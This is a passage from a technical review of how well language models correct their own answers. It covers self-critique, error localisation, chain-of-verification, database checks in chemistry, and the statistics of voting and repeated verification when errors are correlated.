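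Stechly and colleagues studied the parts of the loop separately, using problems that a program can check perfectly. Besides graph colouring, they used the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24, and Blocksworld, where the player plans how to restack a set of blocks. They also used Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same kind of planning problems with the familiar words disguised. GPT-4 attempted 100 problems of each type. The loops ran for up to 15 rounds, and in each round GPT-4 was given all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them.

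| Task | Single answer | GPT-4 criticises itself | Program says only "wrong" | Program names the first error | Program checks 15 fresh samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% |

Self-critique lowered the score on three of the four tasks, while checking by a program raised it on all four. In the last column, GPT-4 received no criticism and answered the same prompt repeatedly until the program accepted an answer, which kept most of the gain. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the benefit came mainly from having many guesses and a reliable way to check them. That fits three of the tasks, but in Blocksworld naming the first error raised the score from 60% to 87%, so accurate criticism can help.

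Blocksworld was also the one task on which self-critique worked, and GPT-4's acceptance rates and first-attempt accuracy help explain why. On a broad set of Game of 24 puzzles, it accepted 79% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. It was slightly worse at telling them apart in Blocksworld, where it accepted 85% of right plans and 19% of wrong ones. But about 40% of its first Blocksworld plans were right, compared with only 5% of its first answers to the hard Game of 24 puzzles. At those rates, out of 100 first attempts at each task, it would accept about 34 right plans and 11 wrong ones in Blocksworld, and about 4 right answers and 10 wrong ones in Game of 24.

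GPT-4 accepted only 3 of 103 correct plans in Mystery Blocksworld. Disguising the words does not change the logic of a check, so this drop from 85% to 3% supports the view that GPT-4 relied more on familiar patterns than on working through the plan. Its written criticism was also unreliable. When it reviewed colourings, it often complained about nonexistent links between points.

### Finding an error and fixing it

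Perhaps models can correct a mistake once they know where it is, but struggle to find it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested the two skills separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to tasks such as sorting words alphabetically, and labelled the first mistake in each, if there was one. Human annotators agreed almost perfectly on where the mistakes were. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, found the right step (or correctly reported no mistake) only 53% of the time. Given the true location, a model corrected enough wrong solutions to raise accuracy on all five types of task, and it seldom changed a right answer to a wrong one.

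Checking more thoroughly did not solve the problem. The models wrongly flagged more correct solutions when they judged every step separately, and more still when they reasoned about each step first. Tyen and colleagues suggest this is because every additional judgement is another chance to see a mistake that isn't there. If a model wrongly rejects 5% of correct steps, it will reject at least one step in 46% of correct twelve-step solutions.

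Telling a model the wrong location of an error can be worse than giving it no location. When Li gave models their own guesses about where their errors were, GPT-3.5 corrected 16% of its wrong solutions, compared with 27% without the guesses, and Claude 3 Haiku corrected 13%, compared with 29%. The guesses may have been poor, or they may have made the models stick to their faulty reasoning.

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, made errors easier to find by changing how the model writes its solution. Their method, Thought-ICS, has four steps:

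1. The model writes a solution one complete step at a time.
2. A verifier decides whether the final answer is right. If it accepts, the process ends.
3. If the verifier rejects the answer, the model looks for the first wrong step.
4. The model returns to the point just before that step, writes a new continuation, and goes back to the verifier.

They tested eight open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters on 540 problems in mathematics, science and common sense. With the correct answers as verifier, the method raised accuracy by 20–40%. The models usually went back far enough to leave only correct steps behind them, and a fresh continuation from such a point was two to four times as likely to be right as one that started after an error. (Three stronger models decided where the first error was, and all three agreed only about half the time, so these measurements are approximate.)

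### Broken and fixed answers without the labels

The results changed when the models had to verify their own answers. Samanta and colleagues tried a single verdict and three ways of combining nine verdicts. The table shows averages over the rounds of the loop.

| When the model revises | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers broken | Wrong answers fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
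| A single verdict is "wrong" | 67% | 32% | 10.9% | 6.2% |
| Any of nine verdicts is "wrong" | 31% | 5% | 21.4% | 8.1% |
| Most of nine verdicts are "wrong" | 70% | 30% | 12.7% | 6.3% |
| All nine verdicts are "wrong" | 95% | 65% | 6.0% | 3.5% |

Under every rule, the share of right answers that became wrong was larger than the share of wrong answers that became right. By the break-even formula, the single-verdict loop would help only a model that was right less than 36% of the time. Taking a majority of nine verdicts barely changed the acceptance rates, and the stricter and looser rules mostly reduced one kind of error while increasing the other.

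The single-verdict figures also suggest that the repair step is weak. Roughly a third of the right answers became wrong after the verifier rejected them, while only about one in eleven of the rejected wrong answers became right. With a better verifier, fewer right answers would be lost, but many wrong answers would remain.

The verifier became worse at recognising right answers as the loop continued. This is probably partly a selection effect, because the right answers it recognises easily leave the loop at once, and those that stay are ones it has already rejected.

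The loop's effect on accuracy depended on how it ended. When the verifier accepted an answer, the loop had made 2.5% of the right answers wrong and corrected 6.4% of the wrong ones. It had made 51% of the right answers wrong when the verifier rejected an answer but the model could find no wrong step, and 77% when the loop ran out of rounds. Samanta and colleagues therefore added a rule that returns the model's first answer in the last two cases. With this rule, the loop improved accuracy overall and did better than Self-Refine and chain-of-verification for every model except the smallest Llama. The researchers designed the rule after seeing which endings made the most right answers wrong, so the gain may be smaller on other problems.

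Results for small models are mostly negative. In *SIEVE*, Kim tested six Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models, with 2 to 31 billion parameters, on GSM8K and on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. A plain self-check did not raise any model's GSM8K score. Qwen3.5-4B lost 15.5 percentage points, while the losses for somewhat larger models were small enough to be due to chance. The Gemma models seemed to gain on HumanEval, but those gains could also be due to chance.

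Kim also tried a more capable outside verifier, Gemini 3 Flash Preview. On GSM8K, it wrongly rejected 0% to 14.4% of correct answers, depending on which model wrote them, and accepted up to 89.5% of wrong answers from the Gemma models. A verifier that performs well on one model's answers can therefore miss most of another's errors. In *Entrospect*, Yan, Lin and colleagues also found that Self-Refine did not robustly improve the performance of models with 10 billion parameters or fewer, even compared with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting.

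### Where revision has helped

The best evidence for self-correction comes from *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026), which tested five newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, without labels or outside feedback. Self-correction helped most clearly on SAT problems, where the task is to find true or false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. Like Sudokus, these problems can be hard to solve but are easy to check.

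One round of revision raised accuracy on SAT from 35% to 65% for Mistral Large, from 76% to 94% for Claude Haiku and from 79% to 93% for DeepSeek. On average, it removed about two-thirds of the errors and made almost no right answers wrong. It corrected 17.9% of all Claude Haiku's answers and made none wrong. GPT-4 had earlier rejected nearly every correct graph colouring, although colourings are just as easy to check in principle. The newer models seem much better at carrying out an explicit check, although the two tasks differ.

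Gains were smaller and less consistent on BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. On its multiple-choice questions, Claude Haiku changed 12.75% of all answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong, so its accuracy fell slightly. Stav and colleagues had two language models rate how easy the answers to each BBEH task were to check. Revision helped more on tasks with higher ratings (rank correlation 0.65). It had little effect on accuracy, or lowered it, on tasks such as recommending a film, which offer few facts to check and need little reasoning.

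Some of the other gains are weaker evidence of error detection. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite improved from 16.5% to 23.5%. It broke about half of its right answers but fixed about one in five of its wrong ones, which made up five-sixths of the total. Guessing among six options would give about the same accuracy as its initial 16.5%, and a model that replaces one guess with another risks little accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro started at 34% on the same questions and gained about one percentage point, fixing 10.6% of all answers and breaking 9.3%.

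Stav and colleagues compared revision with a single answer, but not with a vote or any other use of the additional calls. Their results show that a second pass can help, but not that it is the best use of those calls. For SAT problems, a developer would do even better to use a short program, which can check a proposed solution without error.

### Rechecks inside a model's reasoning

Many reasoning models already check themselves before they answer. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) split the reasoning of four open models on competition-style mathematics problems into steps and had GPT-5 classify each one. Often a third or more of the steps were comments on the model's own reasoning. Some of these changed the approach to the problem, while others rechecked an earlier result. About 85–95% of the rechecks only confirmed the earlier result.

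A human expert labelled 1,000 of the steps that GPT-5 had marked as reflective and agreed with GPT-5 on 89%. The expert found that 54 of 482 rechecks (11%) corrected an error. This share may depend on the problems and the labelling, because GPT-5 labelled about 30% as necessary in a separate collection of 10,000 rechecks from older competition problems.

If 90% of the intermediate results are right, a perfect verifier would confirm 90% of them, so a high confirmation rate doesn't by itself mean the checks are poor. The study also counted a recheck as a confirmation when it missed a real error, so its confirmation rate includes both correct results and missed errors. This rate measures how rarely rechecks change anything, but not what share of errors they catch.

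A second experiment measured the value of rechecks more directly. Long and colleagues trained a small classifier to detect when a model was about to recheck something, then inserted a sentence saying that no check was needed. Suppressing every detected recheck shortened the reasoning by 11–13% and lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 percentage points in the three models tested. So the rechecks did help accuracy, even though most of them changed nothing.

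The team then suppressed a recheck only if similar ones in the collection had rarely found an error. This shortened the reasoning by 8–9% on average. Accuracy stayed roughly the same, rising by about half a point for two models and falling by 0.9 points for the third. Many rechecks therefore appear unnecessary, and past results can help identify them.

### Choosing among several answers

A model can also use its judgement to choose among its own samples instead of writing a better answer. Jain tested this in *The Self-Verification Cliff* on 86 problems from the AIME mathematics competition. GPT-5.4-mini produced eight solutions to each problem and then picked one. At least one of the eight was right on 47 problems (54.7%), but the model picked a right one on only 36 (41.9%).

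Jain reports that self-selection still recovered 36% of the possible improvement, which implies that a single sample was right about 35% of the time and that picking among eight samples gained about 7 of the 20 percentage points available. Gemini 3.5 Flash recovered 43%. Majority voting did not close the gap, because the samples for these problems often gave many different answers.

Replacing the model's own judgement with a stronger verifier from another company raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points, while a weaker verifier lowered it by 2.3. On 86 problems, that is three more correct answers and two fewer, and such small changes can't establish that an outside verifier must be at least as capable as the generator. Jain also found a larger gap for the stronger of the two generators and concluded that the gap widens with capability, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

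The selection method may matter as much as which model does the selecting. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) had verifiers compare two candidates at a time on several aspects of quality, again with eight candidates per problem. When models judged their own answers, pairwise comparison beat both majority voting and a method that approved or rejected each answer separately. It helped most on harder problems, such as those in Humanity's Last Exam and chess. Voting remained competitive on AIME, where the models' accuracy was already high.

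## Chain-of-verification: answering separate questions about a draft

In chain-of-verification (CoVe), a model answers questions about the separate claims in its draft, rather than critiquing the answer as a whole as it does in self-critique. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues designed CoVe for lists and longer texts, where one answer can contain many claims, some right and some wrong (*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, 2023).

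### The four steps

The paper's main example is a request to name some politicians born in New York City.

1. The model drafts an answer. The draft includes Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg.
2. The model reads the request and the draft, then writes questions that test the draft, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
3. The model answers these questions. It gives Chicago for Clinton, Queens (a part of New York City) for Trump and Boston for Bloomberg.
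4. The model writes a new answer that takes the replies into account. Trump stays on the list, while Clinton and Bloomberg drop out.

ChatGPT made both mistakes when Dhuliawala and colleagues asked it for such a list, and again when they reworded the request. It answered short questions about individual politicians more accurately.

The main experiments used Llama 65B, an open model from Meta. It had not been trained to follow instructions, so each prompt included a few worked examples. For biographies, the prompt in step 4 attributed the verification answers to "another source", although the model had written them itself.

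### What the model sees while it checks

If the draft is in the prompt when a language model answers the verification questions, the model may copy the draft's errors. Dhuliawala and colleagues tested four variants of CoVe that differ in what the prompt contains at this step.

| Variant | What the model sees when it answers a question | Birthplace lists | Category lists | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
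| No check | – | 0.17 | 0.12 | 55.9 |
| Joint | The draft, the questions and its earlier replies | 0.29 | 0.15 | 60.8 |
| Two-step | The questions and its earlier replies | 0.36 | 0.21 | – |
| Factored | One question | 0.32 | 0.22 | 63.7 |
| Factor-and-revise | One question, with a separate comparison afterwards | – | – | 71.4 |

The birthplace lists, built from Wikidata, name people of a given profession born in a given city. The category lists cover harder requests, such as Mexican animated horror films. The score for both kinds of list is precision, the share of listed items that are right. The biography score is FactScore, the percentage of stated facts that a separate language model judges true using retrieved documents.

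Hiding the draft improved every score, as expected if the model had been copying from it. But copying was only part of the problem. For biographies, the joint variant added 4.9 points even with the draft in view, and the factored variant added another 2.9. The largest gain, 7.7 points, came from the comparison step in factor-and-revise, where the model checks one claim from the draft against one verification answer and labels the claim consistent, partly consistent or inconsistent.

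This comparison can also reject a true claim if the verification question asks about a different fact. In one of the paper's examples, the draft says the United States annexed Texas in 1845. The verification question asks when Texas seceded from Mexico, and the model answers 1836. Dhuliawala and colleagues say the comparison should detect an inconsistency, but the dates refer to different events and both are correct.

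A question can also reintroduce a claim from the draft, which the model may then accept. When asked where John F. Kennedy Jr. was born, ChatGPT correctly said Washington, D.C., but when asked whether he was born in Boston, it said yes and then named a hospital in Washington as his birthplace. It also gave the right birthday for Fumio Kishida, a former Japanese prime minister, but agreed when a yes/no question suggested a date two days earlier.

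On the category lists, factored CoVe had a precision of 0.22 with open questions and 0.19 with yes/no questions. With the joint variant, both kinds of question gave 0.15, which makes sense because the model could already see the claim in the draft. With only 55 test requests, the 0.03 difference is weak evidence by itself, but the ChatGPT examples support the same conclusion. A verification question should therefore ask for the fact without stating the draft's version of it.

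### What the gains consisted of

Most of the improvement on lists came from deleting names. Without a check, the average birthplace list had 0.59 right names and 2.95 wrong ones. With two-step CoVe, it had 0.38 right names and 0.68 wrong ones. If the final lists contained no new names, the check kept about 64% of the right names and 23% of the wrong ones. The check was clearly somewhat selective, but the final lists averaged only about one name, and roughly a third of the names were right.

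Biographies lost less, with the number of facts falling from 16.6 to 12.3 under factor-and-revise. Multiplying these counts by the FactScores gives roughly 9.3 true facts before and 8.8 after, while false facts fell by about half, from 7.3 to 3.5. Shorter text alone probably doesn't explain the higher share of true facts. When Dhuliawala and colleagues cut the biographies of another model, Llama 2 70B Chat, to ten sentences, its FactScore rose only from 41.3 to 42.7.

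CoVe can also add correct information. On 418 questions with several short answers each, such as who invented the printing press and in what year, precision rose from 0.40 to 0.50. Recall, the share of the expected answers that the model gave, rose from 0.38 to 0.46, which could not have happened if CoVe had only deleted answers.

These results are for a 2023 model. The experiments compared CoVe only with single answers, not with other methods that make the same number of model calls, such as sampling several lists and keeping the names that recur.

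### Facts the model fails to use and facts it lacks

About 17% of the names on Llama's birthplace lists were right, but the model correctly answered about 70% of the verification questions about individual names. It often had the fact that would have ruled out a name but didn't use it when writing the list.

One likely reason is that writing the list requires the model to recall people from their birthplace, while the verification question asks for a birthplace given a person, which is how biographies usually present the information. A short question also removes the influence of earlier list items, which make another famous New York politician a plausible next item regardless of where that person was born.

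The 17% and 70% figures measure success at different tasks, so the gap between them doesn't show how many errors CoVe can remove. About 27% of the wrong names remained after the factored check. If the model's mistaken birthplaces had been random cities, few would have matched the city in the request, and the check would have removed more of the wrong names. Perhaps the model often repeated its original error and gave the requested city again. It may also have kept names that its own answers contradicted, or failed to check the person's profession. The published averages don't show which of these happened.

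Hiding the draft does not help when the model has learned a false fact. If the model had learned in training that Clinton was born in New York, it would answer "New York" to the verification question. That answer would seem to support the error, and Clinton would stay on the list. Solving the whole question again with the first answer hidden has the same limit.

If the model hasn't learned a fact, as with DeepSeek-V3 and Adam Kalai's birthday, it answers the verification question with another guess. If the two guesses differ, the model can delete the claim from a list or biography. But if the user needs a date, there is no reason to prefer the second guess to the first.

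Dhuliawala and colleagues acknowledge that what the model knows limits how much CoVe can improve its answers. PerplexityAI, which retrieves documents, still did better than Llama with CoVe on very rare facts, but worse on more common ones. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) similarly warns that in engineering, CoVe without outside data may confirm wrong answers.

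*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) uses "knowledge gap" for the hallucination rate at the start of a response and "knowledge degradation" for the relative increase as the response gets longer. It reports that hallucinations build up faster in bigger models. A separate question lets the model start afresh, so CoVe should be better at catching errors that build up over a long response than errors present from the start. This prediction is based on how the method works and still needs a direct test.

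### A test in chemistry and materials science

In the most informative re-test on recent models, *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen3-235B on prompts about specific compounds and materials. CoVe can be compared with a check against outside databases on three types of claim: molecular formulas, formation energies (the energy change when a material forms from its elements) and space groups (the symmetry classes of crystals).

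For the database check, a program extracted each claim from the model's answer and looked it up. If a claim failed, the program gave the model the reference value and prompted it to answer again. The table shows the share of stated values that were wrong, pooled over the four models.

| Type of claim | No check | CoVe | Database check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular formula | 21.7% | 18.8% | 4% |
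| Formation energy | 31.3% | 29.5% | 24% |
| Space group | 5.8% | 6.0% | No significant change |

CoVe improved results on formulas about a sixth as much as the database check did. Polat and colleagues do not count CoVe's small change on formation energies as an improvement. The 29.5% figure is adjusted because the grading program misread a special minus sign that CoVe's answers often used. Neither method helped on space groups, where the models made few errors to begin with.

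CoVe also needed four model calls per answer, while the database check averaged 1.75 because it triggered a new answer only when a claim failed. Ordinary self-critique took three calls and raised the error rate on formation energies from 31% to 38%, correcting 35 wrong answers but making 55 correct ones wrong.

Most of the formula errors involved facts the models probably lacked. The error rate was zero for well-known compounds and 58% for the most recent ones, such as new drugs. These gaps in knowledge also explain why the database check helped some models much more than others. It cut Qwen3-235B's formula errors from 46% to 1% and DeepSeek's from 20% to 2%, but GPT-5.5's error rate was only 1% before any check. Polat and colleagues report CoVe's results only as an average over the models, so its benefit for one of them could have been larger than that average.

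Their mathematics splits the chance of fixing a wrong answer, called r in the earlier formula for revision, into two parts: d, the share of wrong claims that the check detects, and s, the share of detected errors that the model then fixes. If almost no right claims become wrong, then:

error rate after = error rate before × (1 − d × s)

For molecular formulas, the database check detected 82% of the errors, and the model fixed 97% of those once it had the reference value. Together, these rates would reduce the initial error rate of 22% to 4.5%, close to the observed 4%.

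Without a reference value, s can be close to zero for a fact the model never learned. The error rate would then stay almost the same even if the check detected every such error, unless the model withdrew the wrong answers.

Polat and colleagues also tested detection without a reference value. They added a second detector that flagged formation energies when repeated samples disagreed. This raised the detection rate from 19% to about 94% where a program could extract the values. But accuracy did not improve. Only 46% of the flagged answers were right after the model tried again, and the detector had also flagged 94% of Claude Sonnet 5's correct values.

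On the rarer molecular formulas, disagreement between samples detected 86% of the errors, because the models gave many different wrong formulas. Polat and colleagues had expected the samples to agree on a single wrong formula. Resampling was still a poor way to find the right formula for these compounds.

For many formation energies, by contrast, the models could produce roughly the right value but did not do so reliably. Generating eight answers and reranking them cut the error rate to 21%, better than the database check. CoVe made little difference even here, plausibly because each verification answer is one more unreliable attempt at the same value. If it conflicts with the draft, the model still has to choose between them.

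The database check had problems too, because an outside source helps only if it measures the same thing as the claim. An early version flagged 116 band gaps (a property that affects how a material conducts electricity) as errors, but 107 of them were correct experimental values. The database contained calculated values, which are typically lower than experimental ones.

### Re-tests on reasoning problems

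Few published studies have re-tested CoVe on current text models. Two broader studies tested it on older models, mostly with reasoning problems rather than the factual lists and biographies that Dhuliawala and colleagues designed it for.

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports the more favourable results, from tests of nine models on seven sets of questions. CoVe raised average accuracy on six of the seven sets. The largest gain was on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, from 18.6% to 37.4%. But if the questions kept their usual four options, random guessing would score 25%, so the low starting point suggests a problem with the first prompt or the answer format. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems and on HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts, CoVe scored within 0.3 points of asking the model to reason step by step.

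Results for individual models varied widely. CoVe raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on GPQA from 31% to 52%, but lowered it on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 85% to 73% and on programming problems from 92% to 83%. Each set had about 100 questions, so some of the smaller differences are probably due to chance.

Tie and colleagues also tested CoVe on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On HotpotQA, it fixed 52.1% of the wrong answers and broke 6.7% of the right ones, a much better ratio than in most of the self-critique experiments above. By the break-even formula, a check with these rates raises accuracy only if the model is right less than about 89% of the time. Claude was already right 88.3% of the time, so CoVe raised its accuracy only to 88.5%.

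They report one model call per problem for CoVe on MATH, so the draft was presumably still in view when the model answered the verification questions, as in the joint variant. Hiding the draft might have given different results.

Samanta and colleagues used the factored variant. Their models wrote two to four questions about the steps of a solution, answered each one without seeing the solution, and then revised the solution once. For the four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, average accuracy over six tests fell by about 1 to 4 percentage points. GPT-OSS-20B gained about 3 points on average, but its accuracy rose from 21% to 39% on AIME competition problems and fell from 71% to 53% on MathQA, a set of arithmetic word problems.

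A fact such as a birthplace can be checked on its own, but a step in a calculation usually depends on earlier steps. If a verification question leaves out a necessary condition, the model can correctly answer a slightly different problem. If the question includes a mistaken result from an earlier step, it reintroduces part of the draft. This could explain some of the losses on mathematics, though neither study tested it.

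### More questions can make the check worse

Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Rethink*, tested whether writing more verification questions makes CoVe more thorough. They used Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that answers questions about images. The model wrote and answered one, two or three questions about its first answer, then gave a yes/no verdict. If the verdict was "no", it tried again.

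| Check | Everyday images | School science | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 43.4% | 79.8% | 52.8% |
| One self-written question | 51.7% | 81.4% | 53.7% |
| Two self-written questions | 50.6% | 80.9% | 52.1% |
| Three self-written questions | 50.2% | 80.6% | 51.4% |
| Five fixed prompts, tested separately | 47.2–52.4% | 81.6–82.2% | 55.0–57.0% |

Accuracy fell with each added question on all three tests. On the table test, checking with two or three questions was worse than not checking. On the science and table tests, every fixed prompt for a direct verdict did better than any number of questions the model wrote itself.

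Zhu and colleagues describe the self-written questions as less stable than the fixed prompts. They suggest that the questions can carry over the model's original uncertainty, distract the model from the user's question or introduce new errors before the verdict. The experiment measured final accuracy and did not separate these causes. Accuracy also fell only slightly, by 0.8 to 2.2 percentage points, when the number of questions rose from one to three, and these results come from a single small model.

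In the same paper's main comparison, a full version of CoVe raised three small models' average accuracy on five image tests by 2.3 to 3.0 points. A simpler self-verification method did about as well or slightly better on average, so having these models write their own questions added nothing to the average gain from checking.

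## How shared errors limit repeated checks

When one verdict from a weak verifier adds little, a developer can collect more, since each extra vote or verdict requires only another model call. The strength of the evidence from several that agree depends on conditional independence, which means that once we know whether an answer is right, knowing one verdict on it doesn't help predict the next. If the verdicts are conditionally independent, repeated checks by even a poor verifier can make accepted answers almost certain to be right. Otherwise, each further check adds less than the last, and the gains can stop well short of certainty.

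### What independent checks would achieve

The basic result for majority votes comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who in 1785 considered a jury choosing between two options. He assumed that the jurors err independently and that each has the same probability of being right. As the jury grows, the majority's reliability approaches 100% if each juror's probability of being right is above one half, and zero if it is below.

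If three jurors are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78.4% of the time. All three are right 34.3% of the time (0.7³), and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time (3 × 0.7² × 0.3). With 11 such jurors, the majority would be right 92% of the time, and with 21 it would be right 97% of the time.

Accepting verdicts would accumulate even faster. Aksu proves that if the verdicts are conditionally independent, each acceptance multiplies the odds by the same factor, the true acceptance rate t divided by the false acceptance rate f:

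odds after k acceptances = odds before × (t ÷ f)^k

In Aksu's example, a generator is right 55% of the time, and a verifier accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Each acceptance multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 4, so five in a row raise the probability to 99.9%. Aksu estimates that a vote among samples from the same generator would need about 1,400 samples to do as well.

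The rule also overstates how much repeated checks by a bad verifier help. In the first worked example, the verifier passed 70% of wrong answers, and one acceptance raised the probability of a right answer only from 70% to 76%. Ten independent acceptances would raise it to 98%, which is hard to believe for a verifier that misses most errors. That figure assumes that an error that has already passed nine checks is no more likely than any other error to pass the tenth.

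Software engineers once hoped for the same kind of gain from writing a program several times and taking the majority output. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 students at two universities write the same missile-defence program separately, then ran every version on a million test cases. Each version succeeded on more than 99% of them. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as if failures had been independent, and eight versions failed together on two cases. Some of the shared faults came from the same gap in understanding. For instance, more than one programmer covered only one of the two ways three points can form a straight line.

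### Votes when some questions are harder than others

A model's samples for a given question are independent draws, but across questions they can be correlated. A wrong first sample suggests that the question is hard for the model, and therefore that the second sample will be wrong too.

Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, makes this precise for questions with two possible answers. Each question has its own probability q that a sample is right. The model's accuracy, μ, is the average of q over all questions. Two samples of the same question are both right with probability q², so the share of questions on which both are right is the average of q². If q were the same everywhere, that share would be μ². The excess over μ² is the variance of q, and dividing it by the variance of a single right-or-wrong score gives the correlation between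 two samples:

correlation = (average of q² − μ²) ÷ [μ × (1 − μ)]

The correlation is 0 if every question has the same q, and 1 if the model answers each question either always correctly or always incorrectly. The table compares four imaginary models that each answer correctly 70% of the time.

| How q varies between questions | Correlation | Three votes | Very many votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on every question | 0 | 78.4% | 100% |
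| 100% on seven-tenths of questions, 0% on the rest | 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 80% on seven-eighths of questions, 0% on the rest | 0.33 | 78.4% | 87.5% |
| 100% on 44% of questions, 47% on the rest | 0.33 | 69.1% | 44% |

Suppose two language models each answer 70% of questions correctly when sampled once. The first has a 70% chance of being right on every question, and its samples are independent, like the jurors' votes in Condorcet's jury theorem, so a majority vote over several samples improves its accuracy. The second is always right on 70% of the questions and always wrong on the rest, so voting never helps it. A test that takes one sample per question can't distinguish the two models, but a second sample can, because the first model would give one right and one wrong answer on 42% of the questions and the second never would.

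The last two models have the same accuracy and the same correlation, yet voting takes one to 87.5% and the other to 44%. With enough votes, a question's outcome depends only on whether q is above or below one half. The fourth model has many questions on which it is right slightly less than half the time, and voting turns these near-misses into certain failures. (With more than two options, the right answer can win with less than half the votes.)

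Liu also gives a condition under which three votes must help. On one question, three votes are right with probability 3q² − 2q³, so their overall accuracy depends on the average of q³. Two samples per question don't reveal this average, but they do limit its range. Liu takes the worst case in that range and proves that, for a model that is right more than half the time, three votes beat one whatever the distribution of q if and only if

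correlation < 1 − 1 ÷ (2μ)

For a model that is right 70% of the time, the limit is 0.286. In terms of counts, pairs of samples with exactly one right answer must be more than twice as common as pairs with two wrong answers. The third model in the table fails this test (28% against 16%) but still gains from voting, so failing means only that two samples can't guarantee a gain.

*When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (Liu, 2026) classifies the ways accuracy can change as votes are added, and shows that an early gain can later reverse. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on half the questions and 45% of the time on the other half. One sample gives 62.5% accuracy, three votes give 66% and eleven give 68%. With 101 votes, accuracy falls to about 58%, and it approaches 50% as the number of votes grows. A developer who tested only three votes would have no reason to expect this decline.

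Liu tried the two-sample method with three small open models on two yes/no tasks, judging whether two questions are duplicates and whether a sentence answers a question. In two settings with very random sampling, the method guaranteed that three votes would raise accuracy by at least 0.7 percentage points, and adding the third sample raised it by 3.2 and 4.7 points. At a low temperature, two samples from a Qwen model disagreed on only about 0.6% of the questions. Three votes can change accuracy by at most half the disagreement rate, so the method could rule out a half-point gain without running the vote. Voting also reversed one ranking, between a Phi model sampled at high temperature and a Llama model sampled at low temperature. The Phi model trailed by 0.9 points with one sample but led by 1.0 point with five.

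### The effective number of votes

Researchers often summarise correlation as an effective number of votes, the number of independent votes that would carry as much information as the correlated ones. For n votes it is

effective votes = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × correlation]

As n grows, the effective number of independent votes approaches 1 ÷ correlation. Aksu points out that at a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth only about ten independent ones. In *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the formula to repeated solutions from one model. On grade-school mathematics problems, 32 samples reached 96–98% of the limit for each of three model families. Those percentages imply correlations of roughly 0.4 to 0.6, so the 32 samples were worth about two independent votes.

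This number describes how closely the share of right votes settles around the model's overall accuracy, and it doesn't determine how accurate the vote will be. The third and fourth models in the table both have a limit of three effective votes, but voting makes one more accurate and the other much less accurate. Questions that a model always gets right also raise the correlation, though they don't make the vote less accurate. Aksu's theorem on shared causes is more informative about the vote's accuracy. With very many votes, the share of wrong majorities equals the share of questions on which q is below one half, whatever the correlation.

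### Why later verdicts catch less

Requiring several accepting verdicts differs from voting, because each check removes some answers before the next one starts. Suppose a verifier checks 100 wrong answers. It accepts 50 of them (the easy errors) 10% of the time and the other 50 (the hard errors) half of the time, so its average false acceptance rate is 30%. The first check passes about 5 easy errors and 25 hard ones. Because most of these 30 survivors are hard errors, the second check passes about 13 of them and the third about 6. If every error had an independent 30% chance of passing each check, about 9 would pass the second and fewer than 3 would pass the third.

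Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, turns this into a general formula. Let each error have its own false acceptance rate f. It then passes k separate checks with probability f^k, and a randomly chosen error passes them with a probability equal to the average of f^k over all errors. If right answers always pass, Bayes' rule gives

odds after k acceptances = odds before ÷ (average of f^k)

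Aksu's rule uses the average of f, raised to the power k, which equals the average of f^k at the first check. From the second check on, the average of f^k is larger unless every error has the same f. Aksu's rule therefore overstates the evidence from repeated acceptances whenever f varies between errors. Han also proves that each further acceptance adds less evidence than the one before.

In Han's worked example, half the answers are right, and the verifier accepts 30% of wrong answers on average. The correlation between two verdicts on the same wrong answer is 0.3. Han assumes that f follows a beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1. In the table, reliability is the share of answers accepted by every check that are right, and the last column is calculated from the same distribution.

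| Checks, all accepting | Reliability if independent | Reliability at correlation 0.3 | Remaining errors that the latest check accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% | 30% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% | 51% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% | 62% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% | 74% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% | 86% |

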